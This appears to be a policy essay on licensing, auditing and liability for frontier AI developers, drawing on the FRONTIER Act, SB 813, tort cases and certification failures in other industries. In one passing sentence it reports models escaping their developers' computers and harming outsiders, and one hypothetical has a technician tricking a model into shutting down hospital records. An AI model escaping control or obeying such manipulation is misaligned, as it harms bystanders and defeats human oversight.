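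The threat of losing its licence would give an IVO an opposing incentive, but only if the Under Secretary discovered its mistakes. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, along with stricter financial disclosure. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Experiments in other industries have tested some of these remedies. In the meantime, a hospital reading an audit report should check who chose the auditor as well as who paid.

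### What happens when an auditor finds a problem

Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her September remark appears in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

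The July text of the FRONTIER Act largely supports her view. A developer must answer the IVO's recommendations on time and truthfully, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the bill contains no general duty to carry out the recommendations. A developer could reply that it intended to do nothing, and the IVO could give its opinion that this was inadequate. Unless the danger was imminent or the developer had broken some other rule, the government would then have few ways to make it act.

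Fathom, a non-profit that has championed IVOs, supports the bill but sees the same gap. It wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix weaknesses early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026). Congress could, for example, stop developers from ignoring recommendations by giving them a fixed time to either carry out each one or convince the Under Secretary that it is unnecessary.

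Customers can supply some of the missing pressure. If insurers and hospitals refuse to use a model until its developer fixes what an auditor found, the audit can change the developer's behaviour without a government order. To do this, they need to see the finding and the developer's response, which makes the publication gaps in the July text more serious. Customers also have little influence over a model that the company uses only internally, so oversight would be hardest there. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

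A September 2026 paper that Bogen co-wrote for CDT also warns that the industry might capture the auditing system or use it as a "regulatory moat" to keep smaller rivals out, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds should prevent most of the direct harm to small companies, which would not need an IVO. They would do less to prevent capture, because the few companies that would need an IVO are also the richest and best informed.

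The other worry is that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. When auditors are scarce, it is fair to start with the dangers that could kill the most people, but this limits what customers can conclude from the results. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine a wider range of harms, including false medical information and theft of user data. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could give a developer an entirely favourable report without checking whether its model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's chart summary.

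## What a licence or certificate changes in court

A model that passes its audit can still hurt someone, and the certificate may then affect who pays. Customers therefore need to know how a certificate affects their own legal position, as well as how far it supports the developer's claims.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI model maintain its computer systems, partly because an independent body has certified the developer's safeguards against destructive mistakes. The model misreads an instruction and shuts down the emergency department's records. The hospital loses $2 million from cancelled operations. An ambulance carrying an injured cyclist has to drive to another city, and she loses a leg because of the delay, an injury a court would value at $3 million.

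The cyclist can sue the developer for negligence if she can show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Whether the hospital can recover its $2 million depends mostly on its contract, because American courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. Developers routinely use contracts to disclaim liability and shift it to their customers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. A certificate doesn't change those clauses, so it mainly affects the claim of the cyclist, who never agreed to such a contract.

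### From evidence to immunity

Depending on the law, a certificate or audit could do anything from slightly influencing the cyclist's case to ending it. California's SB 813 is at the weak end of this range, although an earlier version was much stronger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if a government-licensed private body certifies them.

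| Legal effect | What it means for the cyclist | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The court weighs the audit along with everything else | SB 813 as enacted |
| Presumption of due care | The court assumes the developer was careful unless she proves otherwise | Ball's fallback option |
| Defence | She loses if the developer proves it had the certificate, unless an exception applies | SB 813 in 2025 |
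| Bar | The court dismisses any claim that the rule covers | Ball's main proposal |

Under SB 813 as enacted, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, according to the text on GovBuddy. The developer could tell the jury about its audit, and the cyclist could reply that the auditor never tested the model on a hospital's systems. The clause applies whatever the audit found, so a critical audit might help her. The law also doesn't make a developer liable solely because it failed to meet one of the standards.

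A presumption of due care changes less than it seems to, because the cyclist has to prove negligence even without it. It would hurt her most if she had only weak evidence, such as the fact that a well-designed model should not shut down an emergency department. She might need the developer's test records to build a stronger case.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have made certification an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. By that summary, a certified developer that had been careless or even reckless could have defeated the cyclist's claim.

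The defence would have hurt the hospital financially too, because the cyclist could still sue it for relying on the model without a backup. Suppose a court finds the hospital 20% at fault and the developer 80%. Without the defence, the hospital pays $600,000 of her $3 million and loses $2.6 million in all. With the defence, it may have to pay the full $3 million in states where a victim can collect everything from one defendant. It usually couldn't recover the developer's share, because a defendant can normally seek a contribution only from someone the victim could have sued. Its total loss would then be $5 million.

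Suppose the hospital gains $1 million if the developer's safety claim is true and has this accident if it is false. Without the defence, the hospital needs at least a 0.72 chance that the claim is true to justify relying on it. With the defence, it needs 0.83. In the earlier example, a lax authority's licence raised the chance to 0.81. The hospital could rely on a certificate of that quality if the developer remained liable, but not if the certificate also protected the developer from liability to the cyclist.

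Ball's safe harbour would not apply to this accident, because it covers only harm from users' misuse of a model. Suppose instead that a disgruntled technician at the hospital had tricked the model into shutting down the records. The cyclist could then sue the technician, who probably couldn't pay $3 million, or the hospital, but not the certified developer. The developer would lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In this respect Ball's proposal is less generous to developers than the 2025 version of SB 813, even though barring a lawsuit is formally stronger protection than giving the developer a defence.

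Ball would also leave developers liable when a model escapes from their own computers and harms outsiders, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. He suggests lawmakers could limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage, and offer either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection for larger ones. They could instead offer a presumption for every tort claim, though he expects some developers would then decline to take part.

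### Approved devices and approved drug labels

American courts have ruled on how far approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protects the makers of medical products from lawsuits. In 1996 a doctor widening Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the limit on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that FDA approval of the catheter barred claims that its design and label were unsafe.

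The court relied on a federal statute that bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the FDA's. It reasoned that a jury verdict against an approved design would amount to such a requirement. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules if state law gives them a matching claim.

The depth of the FDA's review also mattered. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed a lawsuit over part of a pacemaker that reached the market by a shorter route, where reviews averaged 20 hours. The FDA had found only that the part was substantially equivalent to an older device, which was little evidence that either was safe.

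Drug companies get less protection than device makers. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan and some of it reached an artery. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of this danger but did not rule out the method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold her award against the manufacturer, Wyeth. Congress had not passed a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

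Frontier models are more like Wyeth's drug label than Medtronic's catheter, because a developer can usually add a filter or a warning within days of discovering a weakness. Medtronic could not change its approved design in a way that affected safety without going back to the FDA, so a lawsuit demanding a different design would have put it in a difficult position. An old certificate is a poor excuse for a developer that discovers a weakness and does nothing. A legislature that wanted to give AI developers Medtronic's protection could limit it to the exact version examined, and to reviews deep enough to justify it.

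### Suing the certifier

If the developer is bankrupt or immune, the cyclist may try to sue the body that certified it. American courts have sometimes allowed such claims. Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, then slipped on her kitchen floor and was hurt. She sued Hearst, the magazine's publisher, claiming that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that Hearst had not examined them properly.

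In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court allowed Hanberry's claim for negligent misrepresentation to proceed. Hearst had presented itself as an independent examiner, encouraged readers to rely on its seal and profited when they did. But the court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable (liable even if it had been careful), because Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes that carried its seal. The court did not decide whether Hearst had been careless, but it let Hanberry try to prove it.

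Hanberry relied on the seal herself, whereas the cyclist had probably never heard of the AI certificate. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, someone who makes a careless statement can also be liable to people they should expect to be endangered when others rely on it. The cyclist could argue that the certifier should have expected a hospital's reliance on the certificate to endanger patients.

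The hospital would have more trouble recovering its $2 million from the certifier, because that loss is only financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for negligence over accounts the auditor had prepared for someone else. The court feared that one careless mistake could expose auditors to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with.

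French courts have gone further in a case about breast implants. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required PIP to have its quality system certified before selling the implants, and the German company TÜV Rheinland had certified it. After PIP collapsed in 2010, thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, which replied that PIP had deceived it too.

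A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent. The women had therefore spent years in court without a final ruling, although the certifier was the main party left with enough money to pay them.

In a German case over the same implants, a woman argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to inspect business records, test products or make unannounced visits, but had to act once they had evidence that a product might not meet the rules. The court left it to each country's law to decide when a certifier must compensate patients. An AI certifier that checks only the documents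 a developer gives it could raise a similar defence, so a narrow audit can limit victims' rights to compensation.

Under the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it has assessed comes about. The only exception would be claims for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require.

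The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects suppliers of emergency medicines. To meet that definition, an IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. An IVO that followed its legal duties could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Victims could not demand an IVO's internal documents until the IVO had the chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case and the judge had ruled on any such request.

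This immunity probably would not cover the hospital accident because, as in SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The cyclist could still try to sue the IVO for ordinary negligence. If the same mistake shut down hundreds of hospitals and killed 60 people, their families would have to prove wilful misconduct by the IVO. A hospital that lost only money in that disaster could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied on purpose.

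The immunity would protect careless IVOs in the cases where their mistakes did the most damage. Yet few organisations would take the work without some protection. Suppose an IVO earns $1 million for an assessment and faces a one in 1,000 chance that a court will hold it liable for a $1 billion disaster. Its average loss from such claims would equal its fee. A large accounting firm might buy insurance against this, but a small non-profit with the best experts might not find any.

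Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability for carelessness at several times its fee and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. Victims of a disaster would recover only a small part of their losses from the IVO, but it would have more to lose from poor work. Insurers would also have a reason to look at the IVO's methods. At present the bill relies mainly on the threat of losing the licence. It forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so.

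The bill would not give developers similar immunity. The auditors who check each year whether a developer has followed its own framework would not get it either, unless they were also licensed IVOs.

### Which state laws would survive

If the FRONTIER Act became law, its preemption clause would determine whether the cyclist could still sue the developer. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so the cyclist should still be able to bring an ordinary negligence claim. States could also protect children, set rules for their own purchases of AI, and regulate hospitals and other businesses that use it.

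States could not create their own licences for frontier developers, at least for catastrophic risk. The clause covers any state rule that makes "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" a condition of training or releasing a model. California could probably continue to designate auditors under SB 813, because that law imposes no duty on developers.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for federally licensed auditors would take years to develop. Suppose the bill became law on 1 July 2027. California, New York and Illinois could no longer enforce their frontier AI laws in the three areas from that day. The rules for licensing IVOs would be due in late December. If the first IVO got its licence six months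 later, in June 2028, the largest developers would not have to hire one until June 2029. The first report might not arrive until the end of that year.

ARI is right about this gap, although none of the three state laws requires an auditor to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Relying parties would lose other protections sooner. Developers would not have to publish a federal framework or hire an auditor to check their compliance with it until July 2028, and the annual audits that Illinois has scheduled from January 2028 would not happen. Developers would have to publish new transparency reports from the start, but these would not replace the lost protections. Congress could close most of the gap by keeping each state duty in place until the matching federal duty begins.

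The preemption in the July text would also be permanent. Saxena reported that the broader draft the sponsors released in June would have displaced state laws on how developers build models for only three years, unless Congress renewed the preemption. ARI also worries that the wording could override laws that protect patients and consumers from AI. Losing those laws would matter more to a hospital than losing most rules on catastrophic risk.

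According to Broadband Breakfast, the new version that Representative Trahan outlined on 19 November would make the bill a "floor", letting states keep laws that protect people better than the federal rules. Its *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". That would be hard to judge if, for instance, a state required deeper audits than Congress but gave immunity to developers who passed them, because the law could protect the public better before an accident but worse after one.

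### Immunity in exchange for certification

Supporters of a safe harbour see it as a concession needed to get developers to accept closer scrutiny. Under the plan from Fathom, which backed SB 813, companies would volunteer for a higher standard of care and get some legal protection in return. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that this would not remove all risk but would create "less risk than the industry standard". He was planning a revised bill for 2026, with a different kind of legal protection. Legislators eventually passed a version that gives developers no legal protection, so it is not yet clear whether developers in California will hire IVOs without it.

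Ball thinks lawsuits are a bad way to police misuse in any case. He points out that nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and he expects AI to be just as basic to the economy soon. Lawyers also tend to pursue whoever has the most money, and a jury with no knowledge of AI could set the first important safety standard in a single unusual case. Liability would especially burden developers of open models, since a court could nearly always say that they would have had more control if they had kept the weights private.

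The telephone comparison holds for some kinds of misuse but not all. A telephone company doesn't help a fraudster write the script, whereas a model might help an attacker find a weakness in a hospital's network and write the code to exploit it. The developer can also block many such requests. If it could easily have done so and didn't, the cyclist has a stronger complaint against the developer than a fraud victim has against the telephone company.

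Ball also estimates that only about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% in the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with something better, but the vaccine programme pays injured people from a dedicated fund, and Ball's proposal doesn't include one. A state could ask certified developers to pay into such a fund. The cyclist would then receive some money without having to prove negligence, and developers would still avoid unpredictable verdicts.

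A safe harbour also gives a developer less reason to keep improving once it is certified. Suppose it could fix a weakness for $1 million, and leaving it unfixed creates a 5% chance of $50 million in harm to others. If courts would make the developer pay for half of that harm, leaving the weakness would cost it $1.25 million on average, more than the repair. If it would pay nothing, the repair makes financial sense only if its certifier or customers would notice. Ball's exception for recklessness might catch a developer that knew about the weakness, but it also gives developers less reason to look for weaknesses.

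Immunity could also attract the wrong applicants, because developers with poor safeguards expect more lawsuits and so have more to gain. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 developers make true safety claims. Suppose the other 30 all apply for a certificate, but only 35 of the 70 do. A lax certifier that passes 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones would certify about 32 developers with true claims and 15 with false ones. A certified developer's claim would then have a 0.68 chance of being true, slightly lower than the 0.70 for a developer picked at random. If a strict certifier passed the same share of true claims but only 10% of false ones, the chance would be 0.91.

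Ball proposes a safeguard against lax certifiers. If the government revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer that certifier had approved would lose protection, including those whose models had harmed nobody. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with poor reputations. But the penalty might be too severe to use. If one certifier covered three of the largest developers, officials would hesitate to revoke its licence over a mistake about one, because doing so would expose all three to lawsuits.

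The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for developers when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys $1 billion of property. Victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless or that the model was defective, because usually only the company has the evidence. A certificate would not protect the developer. Hospitals and other businesses that use the model would be exempt.

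Under strict liability, a developer pays for accidents that a safeguard would have prevented, so it has a financial reason to add the safeguard even if no certifier asks for it. This incentive is weaker for the worst disasters. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit is too weak when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A developer worth $500 billion stands to lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $500 billion one. Checks before release are most useful for disasters of that size, which is a reason to combine them with liability instead of trading one for the other.

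The institute's product liability bill would cover smaller accidents, such as the one at the hospital. The cyclist would have to show that the model was defective, and the court would consider how rigorous and independent the developer's tests had been. A good certificate could therefore help the developer, but complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat her claim. If the developer had failed to keep its test records, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer.

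Under that bill, the cyclist could also collect the full $3 million from the hospital if the model was defective and the hospital's own conduct had helped cause the injury. The hospital would then have to recover the developer's share from the developer. The Future of Life Institute would at least stop developers from using contracts to pass their own share to customers.

### Is relying on a certificate reasonable care?

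The hospital could argue that choosing a certified model showed reasonable care. SB 813's clause on audits would support that argument, since the clause covers lawsuits over the use of AI as well as its development. But the audit would be only one piece of evidence. A jury might ask whether the certificate covered the version the hospital was using, whether anyone there had read its limits, and why the emergency department had no paper backup.

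The hospital couldn't settle the matter by showing that every other hospital relied on the same certificate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

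If certificates became common, a hospital that chose an uncertified model might have to explain why. Its lawyers might then recommend certified models even when an uncertified rival had better evidence of safety. To defend choosing the rival, the hospital would need a record of what it had checked and why it found the evidence convincing. A large hospital could produce that record, but a small rural hospital would probably buy the certified model.

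## What other industries show about licences and certificates

A hospital that buys the certified model to protect itself in court is also assuming that certified products are safer than uncertified ones. Nobody can yet test that assumption for frontier AI, because so few developers have undergone a serious audit. Other industries have issued licences and certificates for decades, and researchers have sometimes been able to check whether they were accurate.

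### Why a market may need certificates

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed how trade can collapse when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Suppose the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. All the cars should change hands. But buyers can't tell them apart, so every car has the same price. If that price is $15,000, owners whose cars are worth more keep them. The remaining cars are worth an average of $7,500 to their owners and $11,250 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $15,000. If the price drops to $11,250, more owners of good cars withdraw, and the average falls again. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

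An honest inspector could revive much of this market with a simple pass mark. If the inspector certifies every car worth at least $10,000 to its owner, certified cars are worth an average of $15,000 to their owners and $22,500 to buyers. Even the owner of the best car would accept less than $22,500, so all the certified cars can sell.

The market for frontier AI will not collapse in this way, because customers can see that a model is useful. But they can't see how much its developer spent on safety, so a careful developer struggles to charge for that spending, while a careless rival saves the money. A certificate could help, but Akerlof also mentions guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let customers punish a seller by buying less.

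### What a compulsory standard costs

In 1979, the economist Hayne Leland found that minimum quality standards make society better off in some markets, but that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

In the used-car example, a pass mark of $7,000 would have been enough, because buyers would then value the certified cars at $20,250 on average. If the law instead bans the sale of any car worth less than $10,000, buyers can no longer get the cars worth between $7,000 and $10,000. But the owners of better cars gain, because buyers will now pay up to $22,500. A committee of those owners would be tempted to raise the standard further.

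Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, so hidden quality alone does not justify a licence. Jonathan Berk is more sceptical. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), he argues that prices fall when customers know a market contains charlatans, whereas standards that force the charlatans out reduce competition and raise prices. This argument works best when the customer bears the loss. A low price may compensate a hospital for unreliable chart summaries, but it does not compensate the victims of someone who uses a model to help poison people.

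In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) argued that certification usually makes licensing unnecessary. If patients cannot judge doctors, a certificate gives them the information they need, and they remain free to choose an uncertified doctor. That freedom also limits abuse by certified doctors. If they make the certificate too hard to get, their prices rise and patients switch to uncertified doctors.

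Under licensing, patients cannot legally choose a practitioner who lacks a licence. Friedman cites a survey in which the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn found that three quarters of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of people licensed in the occupation. Some requirements had nothing to do with competence. From 1952, for example, Texas made applicants for a pharmacist's licence swear that they were not communists.

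Yet Friedman, a famous opponent of licensing, took one argument for it seriously, which is that incompetence can harm people who had no part in the transaction. His example is a bad doctor who causes an epidemic. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could also cause one, so this is the strongest argument for licensing AI. The argument is weaker for models that summarise patients' charts, though patients don't choose the hospital's model either.

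### Why a certifier may reveal little

A certifier has trouble charging the people who use its findings because, as Friedman points out, it cannot easily stop one customer from passing them on to others. Many certifiers therefore charge the companies they examine, which affects what the certifiers choose to publish.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers would pay between nothing and $10 million for a developer's model if they knew how safe it was, with developers spread evenly over that range. Customers assume the worst about any developer without a certificate. If the certifier gives all developers the same certificate, each can sell its model for the average, $5 million, and will pay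 almost that much to be certified. If the certifier published exact scores and charged the same fee, at least the weaker half of the developers would refuse to pay, so it keeps more clients by hiding the differences.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But a certifier that publishes only a pass mark isn't always being greedy. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. A voluntary scheme that published embarrassing scores might attract few applicants. Developers couldn't opt out of a compulsory scheme, so if Congress required assessments of AI developers, it could also require detailed results.

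### The websites with a privacy seal

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the sites that displayed it deserved more trust. Edelman used ratings of about half a million of the most visited websites from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form a new email address and counted the messages it received. The software also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

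Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman allowed for popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with web forms or downloads. An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have the seal as a trustworthy one. If a certificate for AI developers worked this badly, a hospital that gave an unchecked claim a 0.7 chance of being true should lower that chance to 0.51 on seeing the certificate.

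TRUSTe, which certified websites, relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and untrustworthy sites had a lot to gain from looking respectable. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

None of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but 3.4% of the 1,554 sites that held it in January 2006 were. Later members may have exploited the reputation that early members earned. The first AI developers to get a new certificate may also be unusually careful, so their good record would be a poor guide to how later holders behave.

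In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. This doesn't show that TRUSTe rejected the right applicants. A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But many users probably took the seal as a general sign of safety, and hospitals could make the same mistake with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

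A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only three untrustworthy sites out of 287, although a number that small could be due to chance. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local business bureau. It was also slow, issued only 631 certificates and later closed the scheme to new applicants.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required outside audits of factories that are likely to pollute heavily. The state regulator certified the auditors, reviewed their certificates every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

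Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 factories and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
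3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and other airborne particles. The engineers found that only 41% did, so at most 44% of the clean reports (41 of every 93) were true. Someone who already knew that 41% of factories complied would have learned almost nothing from a clean report. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

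The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest firms. Gujarat's auditors already had official recognition, but they started reporting truthfully only when their incentives changed. The FRONTIER Act would license assessors but let developers choose among them, so it could leave assessors with a similar incentive to report falsely.

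The factories under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, but nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely took severe action against factories slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Better information changed behaviour mainly at factories that were likely to be penalised.

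Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay incentive mattered. Some false reporting continued, and the engineers doing the re-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Still, the reform cost only about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300.

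### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities also chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Regulators tied what many investors could hold to ratings from officially recognised agencies, so those investors were following something close to the strict rule, but it did not protect them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis.

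Lack of expertise does not fully explain the rating agencies' mistakes. Research cited by Duflo and colleagues found that, at one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Another study found that ratings from an agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

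After the crisis, reformers proposed paying rating agencies a flat fee whatever rating they gave. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier can get around such a rule by making its certificates vaguer. In the model, a certifier limited to flat fees earns just as much as before, but strong and weak sellers become harder to tell apart. Buyers lose nothing on average because prices adjust, but a hospital that needs to know whether a particular model is safe would be worse off. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both restrict fees that depend on the result. To be useful to hospitals, such a rule also needs to set a minimum for what reports disclose.

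### Aircraft

Aviation is the strongest example in favour of licensing. In the United States, airlines, pilots and aircraft designs all need official approval. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a co-author estimated that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, compared with one for every 350,000 in 1968–1977. Licensing doesn't explain all of that improvement, because engines, navigation and weather forecasts also got better. Its share is hard to measure because there are no unlicensed airlines of any size to compare with.

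Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and one in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. In both crashes, the sensor gave a false reading and the software activated repeatedly.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the work on the agency's behalf. Such delegation is old and often sensible, because manufacturers know their designs best. But in an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the responding employees who did this work reported undue pressure. Boeing also made MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, much more powerful late in the design, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

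The FAA could have withdrawn its approval sooner. After the first crash, in October 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so.

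The private testers in Amodei's plan for an FAA-style agency would be separate from the developer, unlike the Boeing employees. But the government would still need its own experts to notice when a developer had changed something important.

### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it on people, normally by comparing patients who receive it with similar patients who don't. Around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Some fail for commercial reasons, but many look promising until a trial shows that they don't work or aren't safe.

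The companies run and pay for most of these trials themselves, but several safeguards help avoid Gujarat's mistake. The companies have to say in advance what they will measure, patients are randomly assigned to get the drug or not, and the FDA can inspect the clinics and reanalyse the data. A company also pays the FDA's application fee whether or not the agency approves the drug.

The FDA's record also shows that an approval supports only the claims that the authority has tested. From 1938 companies had to show that new drugs were safe, but they did not have to prove that the drugs worked until Congress changed the law in 1962. Reviewers then re-examined about 3,400 products that had reached the market under the old rule. By 1984 the FDA had found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

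Even thorough trials miss some dangers. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems later led to a serious new warning, a safety notice or withdrawal for 71 of them, three of which were withdrawn. Regulators could find these problems because doctors and companies kept reporting side effects after approval.

The tests also delay useful drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though critics attribute part of the fall to other causes. Patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to count than those killed by a bad one, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious. An AI authority could be similarly overcautious about a model that prevents medication errors.

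### When recognition is informative

The cases suggest five conditions under which a licence or certificate separates safe products from unsafe ones.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can measure the outcome | Drug trials; factory emissions | Drug effectiveness before 1962, which nobody had to test | Possible for chart summaries; no agreed measure for loss of control |
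| The checker's income does not depend on a good result | Gujarat's central fund | Credit ratings; Gujarat's old system | Developers usually choose their own assessors |
| Someone re-checks the checker's work | Gujarat's repeated readings | The FAA's oversight of Boeing's work on MCAS | No regular system |
| Failures come to light | Aviation; side effects of drugs | TRUSTe's handling of complaints | Some reporting duties, with most reports confidential |
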